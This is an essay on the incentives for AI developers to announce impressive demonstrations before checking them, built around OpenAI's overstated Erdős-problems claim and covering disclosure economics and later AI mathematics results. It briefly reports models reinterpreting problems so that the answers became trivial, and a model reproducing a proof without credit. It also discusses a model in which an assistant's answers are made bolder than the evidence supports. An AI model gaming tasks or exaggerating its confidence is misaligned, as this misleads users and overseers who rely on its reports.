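# Incentives for AI developers to publicise impressive demonstrations rather than check them afterwards

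## What do AI developers announce, and what would checking involve?

AI developers announce their systems through launch-day posts, videos, tables of test scores, research papers and short social media posts. Most of these announcements rely on a demonstration, which is an example of the system's work that the company has chosen to show. Many reach a large audience before anyone outside the company has examined them, and if anyone does check them, it is often people who had no part in the launch. AI systems have by now settled well-known open problems in mathematics, so a mistaken announcement is weak evidence about what AI can do and better evidence about how far readers can rely on what developers tell them.

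An episode from October 2025 is a useful place to start, because it was small and nearly all of the facts are public.

### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions scattered through his papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them for his own use. The list grew into a public website that marks each problem as "open" or "solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

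In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on the site, which is about which whole numbers are sums of members of a given set. It looked too approachable to still be open, he told Howlett (2026) in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. He gave it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which found a published solution. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI, and they used GPT-5, the company's large language model at the time, to search for solutions to every problem on the site that Bloom had marked open.

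The first public remarks were modest. On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, joked that GPT-5 had solved a problem by noticing that someone else had solved it twenty years before. Sellke followed with the fuller results, which eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* summarises as ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then went further than "listed as open", writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Bubeck also used the phrase "found solutions", in a post that about 100,000 people viewed, according to *Erdosgate* by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI.

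Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. He added that the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without describing it as something else. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing". Weil deleted his post and, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*, said he had misunderstood Sellke's post. Bubeck deleted his own post the next day and said that readers had misunderstood him. He later wrote that he had been excited by how such tools help people navigate existing knowledge.

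Marcus did not believe Bubeck's explanation, and The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Bubeck had known what GPT-5 actually contributed. Weil's account is easier to accept, since anyone who did not know how Bloom used the word "open" could have made the same mistake. The public record does not show what either of them intended. A message to Bloom beforehand would have cleared up the meaning, and Bloom's reply suggests that nobody sent one.

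OpenAI's corrected version came on 20 November in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which lists Weil, Sellke and Sawhney among its fourteen authors. The paper describes the ten finds as "previously published solutions" and classifies them as literature search. It also reports one piece of new mathematics from the same exercise, an idea from GPT-5 that settled problem 848 when combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

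### Four questions for a checker

Weil's post was partly true, since ten problems did have solutions and GPT-5 did find them. Separating four things that a checker might want to know makes it clearer what went wrong.

One thing to check is correctness, meaning whether the result is true or the output works. The October claim was sound in this respect. Bubeck and colleagues found the references generally accurate and easy to verify by hand. The main argument for problem 1043 was in German, so they had GPT-5 translate and explain it, then checked it themselves. Mathematics also has a stricter method, formal proof, in which the proof is written in code, in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who used GPT-5.2 Pro with a friend to solve problem 728 in January 2026, certified that proof with Aristotle, an AI tool that writes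 proofs in Lean. Such a check confirms that the steps follow from one another, but it doesn't show whether someone had already published a proof.

That search tests novelty, meaning whether a result is new and whether its sources have received credit, and Weil's post failed this test. Novelty is hard to establish because the checker has to show that no earlier solution exists. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a paper, and even that paper's published review had overlooked it.

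Using GPT-5 did not protect researchers from mistaking a known result for a new one. Bubeck and colleagues describe how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan were delighted when the model proved a bound they had wondered about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound, with exactly the same proof, nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had reproduced it without naming the source. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 333, but within hours another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto had no product to sell, so such errors cannot be entirely due to commercial pressure. Commercial pressure may have more effect on how quickly and prominently people correct them.

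Checkers got better at this after October. Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began recording on the site when a language model had searched for an existing solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate". Producing one takes little effort and would have caught some of these mistakes, though a failed search cannot prove that no earlier solution exists.

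To judge whether an example is typical of what the system does, a reader needs to know how many attempts the developer selected the published successes from. Weil's post gave ten successes and no total. The November paper allows an estimate, since the researchers queried every open problem and the site listed 685 of these at the end of October. Ten finds is therefore about one per seventy searches. That is a decent rate for a literature search, because many of the remaining problems presumably have no published solution to find. A reader who thought that GPT-5 was solving the problems itself would have interpreted the rate very differently.

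In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its system on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open, and its team published the failures as well as the successes. Graders could clearly evaluate 200 of the answers. The Decoder reported that 137 of these were fundamentally wrong and 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the question Erdős had asked. In the other 50, the model had reinterpreted the question so that the answer became trivial. So a company can report how many problems its system attempted as well as how many it solved. Most people who try these tools do not. Tao (2026) explained in a post that January that someone whose AI makes no progress on a problem has "little incentive" to report it, and that reports of failure spread less on social media. He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent. Newer models have since settled much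 harder problems, but the bias he described does not depend on how good the model is. Months later, Bloom and Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, wrote that announced solutions are still "a numerator without a denominator" (Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*).

The last question is whether outsiders can repeat the result. In October they largely could. The prompts were a link to a problem, or a screenshot of it, with an instruction to search. The researchers used internal tools to run many queries at once, but they expected ordinary ChatGPT to give similar answers. Often outsiders cannot repeat a result. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could check the proof but could not run the model. Adamczewski and Bloom,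 drawing on a lecture by Tao, list what outsiders typically do not learn about such results, including how much computing the developer used and how much human experts guided the search.

### Who checks each kind of announcement, and when

The usual point of comparison is a paper in a scientific journal. In peer review, the journal's editors send the manuscript to other specialists before publication. These referees judge whether the work is sound and new, and may ask for changes or advise rejection. They miss things, but someone other than the author has checked the work before most readers see it.

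Checking is also laborious. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research, reviewed its second round as a journal would. Thirty expert referees read 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees to each, and assessed correctness, novelty and the accuracy of citations. The organisers would have to repeat all of that for every new system. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could send in an AI's answers, and Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, told Howlett that about 90 percent of the time a model will produce a solution and sound confident about it. The team had to check every one, which took experts' time even though AI could now write plausible proofs with little effort.

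Outsiders mostly scrutinise AI developers' announcements after publication, if at all. A research result often appears as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has reviewed it. Mathematicians and physicists also routinely publish preprints, but few of theirs come with a company's publicity. Whichever specialists take an interest do the checking. They can do it within hours if someone closely follows the topic, but it can take much longer if it requires a laboratory.

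When a company releases a model, it publishes a launch post that mixes general claims with chosen examples. The company's own staff do most of the checking before release, and customers and journalists do the rest once they have the product. With a video, outsiders have even less to work with, because they see a successful take and cannot count the failed ones. Marcus recalls a 2019 dispute over OpenAI's statement that its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. He looked into the claim, decided that "solved" was misleading, and says the company refused to correct it.

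Most of the test scores in a launch post are self-reported, meaning that the developer tested its own system and published the result, so they may be less solid than they look. The remedy is independent evaluation, in which people outside the company design or run the test. This is easier when the model is available to everyone. For example, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, an outside team tried it on a set of scientific tasks and found it among the best for its cost, though not the most accurate.

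In September 2026 Epoch AI published an independent test of AI models on 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems had become an informal yardstick that needed more rigour. Every model attempts the same problems, so the total against which successes are counted is fixed in advance. The models work without human help, on a budget of $300 each, and must deliver a formal proof. Of the first five models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may well understate what it can do.

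Developers can also have a result checked before they announce it. When OpenAI announced its unit distance result, it published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians, including Bloom, commented on the proof. This was seven months after Weil's post, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that the company was under heavier scrutiny than before. The commentary dealt well with correctness but could do less to show how many attempts had failed. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, wrote in a passage reproduced in the essay *About that Erdős problem* that a published success leaves out all the occasions on which an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

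The October 2025 correction was fast partly by luck. The claim concerned a database with one well-known maintainer, Bloom, who saw the post and had good reason to care how people described his site. Hassabis, as a competitor, had his own reasons to join in. Neither of them had the job of checking OpenAI's statements, and most announcements have no one in Bloom's position to correct them. Yuchen Jin, who co-founded the AI company Hyperbolic Labs, responded to the episode by calling for "better peer review" of claims that AI has made discoveries, according to Futurism's *Do the Math*. That leaves open who would do the reviewing, and what reason they would have to look for mistakes once an announcement has already won attention.

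## What do developers gain by announcing, and by checking afterwards?

A developer can usually check its own announcement better than anyone else can, because it has the model and the record of failed attempts. Whether it does so depends partly on what it would gain. It gets most of the benefit of an announcement within days, while much of the benefit of a check goes to other people, such as researchers who avoid building on a mistake.

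### What an announcement brings in

Some of the gain can be measured in new users. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and people filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT had gained a million users in the past hour, whereas it had taken five days to do so after its launch in 2022. These are the company's own figures, and they show how fast a demonstration can attract users when anyone can repeat it themselves.

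Results in mathematics bring in few customers directly. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, which Marcus published the day after OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May 2026, includes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport suspected that the experiment "might be more about marketing the power of their new model" than about advancing computer-aided mathematics, and noted that many people saw the model as OpenAI's response to Anthropic's large model Mythos. But he added that professional mathematics is a tiny market, and that a company with a brilliant general model would presumably rather show it automating work for the businesses it wants as customers. A mathematician who commented on the post agreed about the market but argued that pure mathematics is a "perfect advertising subject", because everyone thinks it demands enormous intelligence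 and some of its results are easy to verify.

Such advertising works only if people take success in one field as a sign of quality in others. The economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) start from this idea in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. A company may advertise that its model answers 96 percent of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. That figure is little help to someone with a tax question, but the company would like this person to trust the model's tax answer just as much.

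Fortune (2025) reported that company leaders' predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It also reported that many researchers regarded the predictions as marketing spin.

The value of a particular announcement to investors is harder to measure. Economists usually use an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return otherwise expected. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, used this method to study the release of ChatGPT, sorting listed American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release, the more exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than the less exposed ones. OpenAI had no listed shares, so this result shows what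 investors thought ChatGPT meant for other companies. Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value*, found that listed companies' shares fell by about 1.8 percent on the day they announced investments in AI. So investors do react to AI news, but an announcement does not reliably raise the share price of the company that makes it.

Neither study isolates the effect of an impressive demonstration. In the best-known market reaction to a single demonstration, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Private developers have no daily share price, so their value is mainly known when they raise money. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round, according to NDTV, around the time it filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing. No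 one can say how much of that valuation came from revenue and how much from announcements, but at that size even a slight effect from announcements would be worth a lot.

Announcing quickly also helps a laboratory get scientific credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first. If it spends a month checking a result, a rival may announce it first. Researchers presumably like to work where notable results appear, so announcements may also help with recruitment, though this effect is hard to measure.

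Announcements can also influence policy. In Substack's conversation *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company often tells policymakers "This is the worst it will ever be!" He thought that anyone who had last tried a language model a month or two earlier would be "wildly miscalibrated". This is a fair argument for frequent announcements, since officials who rely on an old impression of AI will make worse decisions. But officials who cannot test the newest model have to rely on the company's description of it, which makes the accuracy of announcements more important.

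### Michael Burry's charge

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks that the need to impress investors explains much of what AI companies say. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Burry responded the next night in a post on X, which Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger*, reproduced in full. He called such talk "self-serving" and gave four reasons:

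- Large language models are not AI and will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown would protect the companies already in front.
- "IPOs need hype & puffery", and calling a product so good that it could become dangerous is hype. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)
- The talk provides cover for slowing growth while the companies' listings look likely to slip.

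Burry was complaining about warnings of danger, not demonstrations. His argument about IPOs would apply to both, since investors who hear that a system is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable.

The circumstances partly fit his account. Eastmoney's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed for listings that summer, and that Altman had ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026 because the timing was wrong. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. However, a motive to exaggerate is weak evidence that a statement is exaggerated. Burry has a motive too, since he stands to gain if investors lose confidence in AI. The Miami Herald reported that he had disclosed bets that shares in Nvidia, Micron and a fund of semiconductor companies would fall.

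His first reason is the weakest. In the Substack conversation with Clark, Burry explained that in 2017 he understood "AI" to mean AGI, so his claim that language models are not AI is partly about definitions. By September 2026 these models had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is nothing to slow down. His point about incumbents is stronger, because a general slowdown would help whoever is ahead, whatever the leaders believe about safety.

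Eastmoney reported no direct reply from the companies, but it did report how executives explain their position. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, endorsed a deliberate pace to make sure that development goes in the right direction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier supported a coordinated slowdown as risks grow, and in July he called for a global body, led by the United States, to review the most advanced models. Such outside review would make it harder to exaggerate what a model can do, so a company seeking hype would have reason not to ask for it. Still, an executive can sincerely believe a warning and benefit from the attention it gets. These statements also all concern safety, and they don't show how carefully the companies check their ordinary announcements.

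### What a later check is worth

A small model makes the choice to check easier to think about. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real company.

Suppose that a developer has already announced a result and received the publicity. It now has to decide whether to go back and check. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the announcement contains an error.
- q is the chance that outsiders find the error if there is one.
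- L is the developer's loss if outsiders expose the error.
- S is its loss if it finds the error and corrects it publicly.
- c is the cost of checking.

The gain from the publicity doesn't appear in the list because the developer keeps it either way. If the developer leaves the claim alone, it expects to lose p × q × L. If it checks, it pays c for certain and, with probability p, finds an error and loses S as well. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when pqL is greater than c + pS, which rearranges to:

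p(qL − S) > c

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the developer loses 2 units by checking it, 10 by correcting an error itself, and 50 if outsiders catch the error. Its average loss is then 3 if it checks (2 + 0.1 × 10) and 5q if it doesn't (0.1 × q × 50), where q is the chance that outsiders catch an error. Checking is therefore better for the developer only if it expects outsiders to catch more than 60% of errors.

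Solving the same condition for q gives q > (S + c/p)/L. The table shows how this threshold moves when one number changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Checking pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Checking costs 1 instead of 2 | 0.4 |
| Correcting oneself costs nothing | 0.4 |
| Exposure costs 100 instead of 50 | 0.3 |
| The chance of error is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 1.0 (it never pays) |

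The last row shows that a developer has less reason to check the more confident it is. A company that wrongly thinks its claim is almost certainly right will not check, even if outsiders are sure to find the mistake. The threshold also rises to 1.0 if the check catches only half of the errors. Even a free check is not worthwhile for the developer when q is below S/L, here 0.2, because it may reveal an error that the developer would rather not have to correct.

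Now suppose that the developer checks before announcing. There is no public correction to make, so S disappears, but the publicity is at stake. Let G be the gain from the announcement as first planned and g the gain from an accurate version of it. A developer that announces without checking expects G − pqL. One that checks first expects to receive G if the claim is right and g if it is wrong, minus the cost of the check. Checking first pays when:

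p(qL − (G − g)) > c

The publicity that the developer gives up by being accurate, G − g, replaces S. Suppose that G is 30 and the other numbers are unchanged. If the accurate version is just as attractive, the threshold falls to 0.4. If the accurate version is worth 20, the threshold is 0.6, the same as after the announcement. If correcting the error leaves nothing to announce, the threshold is 1.0 and the developer never checks. An early check is therefore easier to justify than a late one only if the developer loses less by giving up the exaggerated claim than by making an embarrassing correction. Any delay counts as part of c, and each extra unit of c raises the threshold by 0.2, so competition with a rival can easily outweigh the other factors.

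In the model, developers are calculating, but the Erdős episode of October 2025 looks more like an oversight, because with q close to one and c close to zero, even a purely selfish company should have checked.

The model is more useful for comparing kinds of error. If a company announces a false proof of a famous conjecture, specialists will probably find the mistake, but if it doesn't report how many attempts failed, outsiders have almost no way to find out. So the company may have good reason to check that its results are correct but very little reason to check whether its examples are representative. The model leaves out legal liability, the developer's own wish to be truthful, and the effect of one mistake on how people receive the next announcement, all of which would favour checking.

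### Why silence often goes unpunished

If readers were suspicious enough, a developer would disclose unflattering results even without outsiders to catch its omissions. Economists call this argument "unraveling". It holds that sellers will reveal what they know because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews it.

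Suppose four AI developers have systems that succeed on 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of attempts, and readers know these rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes a rate, readers treat each developer as average, at 50 percent, so the developer at 80 percent does better by publishing. The average among the remaining three is then 40, so the developer at 60 percent publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer at 40 percent also publishes. Only the developer at 20 percent stays silent, and readers can work out its rate. Dranove and Jin point out that if this argument held everywhere, governments would have no need to make sellers disclose anything.

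In practice, AI developers often publish successes without saying how many attempts they made, and readers don't conclude that the success rate must be terrible. The argument depends on strong assumptions, several of which fail here. It assumes that buyers can rank products on a single scale of quality, but AI systems are good at some things and bad at others. It assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers know roughly what range of quality exists, and that they notice missing information and draw the right conclusion. It also assumes that sellers can disclose in a way others can verify, but outsiders can't easily check a count of failed runs on a private model.

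Disclosure costs alone can stop the process partway. Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980, and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982, showed that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Dranove and Jin mention that hospitals with high rankings advertise them, while average ones do not.

The argument also fails when buyers cannot tell whether the seller has anything to hide. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that company managers are reluctant to release information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts, because outsiders do not know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Suppose that half of all AI developers have a success rate of 80 percent and half have 20 percent, and that half of each group have never counted their attempts. Those who have counted and found 80 percent will publish. The silent ones are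 developers who never counted, who average 50 percent, and developers who counted and found 20 percent, which gives an overall average of 40 percent. A developer that knows its rate is 20 percent is therefore better off saying nothing, even if its readers reason perfectly.

This gives developers a reason not to check. A developer that has counted its failures must either publish an unflattering number or hide it, while one that hasn't can honestly say it doesn't know the rate. Dranove and Jin describe a 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, which found that a legal duty to disclose can lead sellers to collect less information. For example, a drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies. A rule that AI developers must publish every test result could have the same effect unless it also requires them to run the tests.

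Developers might also share an interest in staying silent. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette manufacturers, none of whom wanted to discuss the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful, because doing so would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company that publicised its failure rates could likewise make readers doubt every company's products more, including its own.

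Real people are less suspicious than the theory requires. In a laboratory game in Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, one player could reveal or withhold private information, and another had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Their beliefs about how the others would respond to silence were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, the others were often not sceptical enough. Readers of AI announcements are in a similar position, since they seldom learn what a company left out. The experiment does not show how professional investors or specialists, who have more practice, would behave.

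A subtler kind of omission involves independent tests. Dranove and Jin report that Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) showed that published credit ratings can be biased even if every agency is unbiased, because a bond issuer can collect several ratings and publish the best. A developer can do the same with accurate scores by choosing which of many benchmarks to put in its launch post.

### More checking and less exaggeration

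Cheng and Reshidi's model, whose latest version is from December 2026, covers the case where users do check and the company knows it. They wanted to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users, but part of their analysis is about exaggeration.

In the model, a user asks an assistant about some unknown quantity and already has a rough idea of the answer. The company has advertised a certain level of reliability, but the assistant may be less reliable than that in the user's field, and the user has to judge this from its answers. A reliable assistant has precise information and can depart confidently from what the user expected, while an unreliable one that reports honestly stays closer to the expected answer because it has less evidence for moving away. Bold answers therefore look like a sign of reliability, so a company that wants its assistant to look as good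 as advertised has a reason to make the answers bolder than the evidence supports.

Checking gives the company less reason to exaggerate, since an exaggerated answer tends to be further from the truth. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check every answer with the same probability, the company's best policy is to multiply the distance between the expected answer and the assistant's honest estimate by a constant factor. The factor falls as users check more often, but it is always greater than one.

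In one of their numerical examples, the assistant's precision in the user's field is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advertised precision is 0.97. If nobody checks, their formula gives an exaggeration factor of about 1.8, so an honest estimate that is 10 units from the expected answer becomes 18 units away. The factor falls to about 1.19 if users check a quarter of the answers, and to about 1.06 if they check every answer. In this example, a modest amount of checking removes most of the exaggeration, but the last few percent remain even if users check everything.

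Some exaggeration remains because a slight exaggeration barely raises the expected penalty. A check measures how far the answer is from the truth, and even an honest answer from an imprecise system would be some distance away. A small shift in the answer raises the expected penalty in proportion to the square of the shift, but raises apparent reliability in proportion to the shift itself. The company therefore always exaggerates at least a little.

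In the simple model of checking above, by contrast, an error either exists or does not, and a high enough q makes the developer check. That model fits claims such as whether a proof is valid, a yes-or-no question that enough scrutiny can settle. The result of Cheng and Reshidi seems the better guide to words like "solved" and "human-level", or to the choice of which example to show first, because these can be stretched by degrees.

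Their result does not transfer directly to launch announcements. The model covers an assistant's answers to individual users who know the company's general reporting policy, and the company's only aim is to look as reliable as advertised. Announcements compete for attention, which would probably make exaggeration more tempting than in the model. Cheng and Reshidi also find that if users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy can reverse, so that some answers move towards what the user already believed. Outsiders tend to examine the most dramatic AI announcements most closely. By analogy, developers could face more pressure to be accurate about a famous conjecture than about a routine product feature that nobody finds surprising enough to test.

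### Corrections and the attention they get

All of this depends on L, the loss from exposure, and L depends on how many people hear about the error. Journalists have long suspected that few do. Scientific American's *Sometimes Science Is Wrong*, an opinion piece by a science journalist, argues that when a discovery makes headlines, its later refutation almost never does. In 1996 scientists announced possible signs of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars, and NASA publicised the claim heavily. Hardly any scientists accept the evidence now, but the journalist still meets people who believe it. John Rennie, a former editor of the magazine, once proposed that journalists wait six months before reporting new research, but he knew that competition between them made this impossible.

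That is one journalist's experience, but some measurements point the same way. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, used three large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general social science. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had more citations than those whose findings held up. The gap did not change after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. If so, researchers cite these papers because the findings are surprising, and surprising findings are also more likely to be wrong.

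Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, compared 3,851 papers that were later retracted with similar papers that were not. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, on social media and in news outlets. By the time of the retraction, interest in the findings had run out, and most of the discussion was about the retraction itself. The researchers concluded that retraction does little to reduce the attention flawed papers get. They also found that Twitter posts about the retracted papers had been more critical than posts about the others, so some readers had noticed problems early.

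Neither study is about companies, and the people who made the errors in both were mostly academics, a further sign that commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reports that within two days of his post about AI companies, Burry turned to the reliability of academic research, citing an essay by the medical researcher John Ioannidis arguing that most published research findings are false.

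Kim and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 22 million enzymes and used it to predict the functions of about 450 uncharacterised enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, reported that all three were right, and published the work in *Nature Communications*, a well-regarded journal. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) reports that the enzyme paper drew 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5 percent of all research on Altmetric, which scores online attention.

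One of the three tested enzymes came from a gene called yciO. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied it more than ten years earlier. The AI system had predicted that yciO had the same function as a related gene, TsaC. De Crécy-Lagard knew this was wrong, because *E. coli* needs TsaC even when yciO is present and highly active. The activity Kim and colleagues had measured for yciO was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

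She and her co-authors then checked the other predictions. UniProt, the public database that supplied the training data, already listed 135 of the supposedly new results. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions, some up to 12 times, which is biologically implausible. One prediction had *E. coli* making a substance called mycothiol, which it does not make. The 135 were not new, the 148 are probably wrong, and together they make up about 63 percent of the 450 predictions. The paper had reported good performance on the standard held-out test data, so the usual score did not reveal these problems, though de Crécy-Lagard's team suspected that some test data had leaked into the training set.

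The critique appeared as a preprint and, according to Thomas, received far fewer views and citations than the original. One pair of papers cannot show how large this difference usually is, and the original had also been public for longer. The case better illustrates how much luck can be involved in finding an error. The journal's referees had missed these problems, and the wider review began because a specialist happened to have worked on one of three enzymes the authors had picked at random.

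Low attention to corrections weakens the incentive to check by reducing both L and q. L falls because fewer people learn about an exposed error. In the illustration, halving L from 50 to 25 pushes the threshold for q above 1, so checking is never worthwhile. q falls because outsiders have less reason to spend weeks on someone else's mistakes if hardly anyone will read the result. Corrections may get more attention when the claim came from an AI company than when it came from an academic. A false claim by OpenAI attracts news coverage that a false claim about enzymes does not, and the correction of Weil's post spread widely within days. Corrections probably get this much attention only when they involve the best-known companies and errors that are easy to explain.

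### Whether exaggeration wins more coverage

The argument so far has assumed that an exaggerated announcement brings in more than an accurate one. Sumner and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this in a study for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They compared the claims in 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the claims in the scientific papers behind them and in 668 news stories about them.

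Many of the press releases exaggerated the research before any journalist was involved. About 40 percent gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, 33 percent made a stronger claim about cause and effect, and 36 percent of those on animal research drew conclusions about humans that the paper did not. News stories mostly followed the release. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release did not. The corresponding figures for conclusions about humans were 86 and 10 percent.

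But Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases were more likely to get into the news, which counts against the idea that overstatement is necessary for publicity. Their study was observational, so they could not tell how the same release would have done with different wording. They also studied universities, whose press officers write for health reporters, and AI companies want more than news coverage. An investor or a potential customer might respond to a stronger claim even if a newspaper does not.

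The findings about failed replications and retracted papers seem to point the other way, since flawed work got more attention in both. The findings can be reconciled because they concern different choices, namely which result to show and how to describe it. Researchers and journalists seem to favour surprising results, and surprising results are wrong more often. Once a result exists, overstating it in the press release may add little attention. This would mean that an AI developer gets most of its publicity from its choice of result and much less from its wording.

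If that is right, developers would lose less by checking the wording before an announcement than they might fear. In the model, G − g would be small, and with the same illustrative numbers checking first would become worthwhile at around q = 0.4. The October claim about the Erdős problems is an example, since the accurate version was also impressive. The incentive to check remains weak when checking could overturn the result itself, because a company that finds its proof is wrong has nothing left to announce.

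## Did the AI mathematics announced in 2026 hold up?

Mathematicians can find a mistake in a published proof without help from the company that announced it, so mathematics is a good field for following up AI developers' claims. OpenAI announced new mathematics several times in 2026. In May it published one result that nine outside mathematicians had examined. In August it published ten, each with a formal proof. In October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with formal proofs for fewer than half of the problems. Readers have found very few errors in the mathematics. Most of the disputes have been about credit and who should do the checking.

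### May: the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives more, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The exponent stays above 1 but approaches it as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), which is still the best limit known. Erdős offered $300 for an answer and raised the prize to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

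OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, so the exponent does not have to approach 1 as n grows. The mathematicians who examined the proof published their own version of it, with comments, in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

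The construction treats the plane as the complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. In Erdős's grid, such differences come from numbers like (3 + 4i)/5. The model replaced the grid's number system with a series of larger ones, called number fields, which contain far more numbers of absolute value 1 with a limited denominator. Each field gives a regular lattice of points in a space of f complex dimensions, where f grows with the field. The proof takes the lattice points inside a region of size R and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in the plane. This gives

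- at most (9R²/δ²)^f points, and
- at least ½ × (uπR²/4vδ²)^f unit distances.

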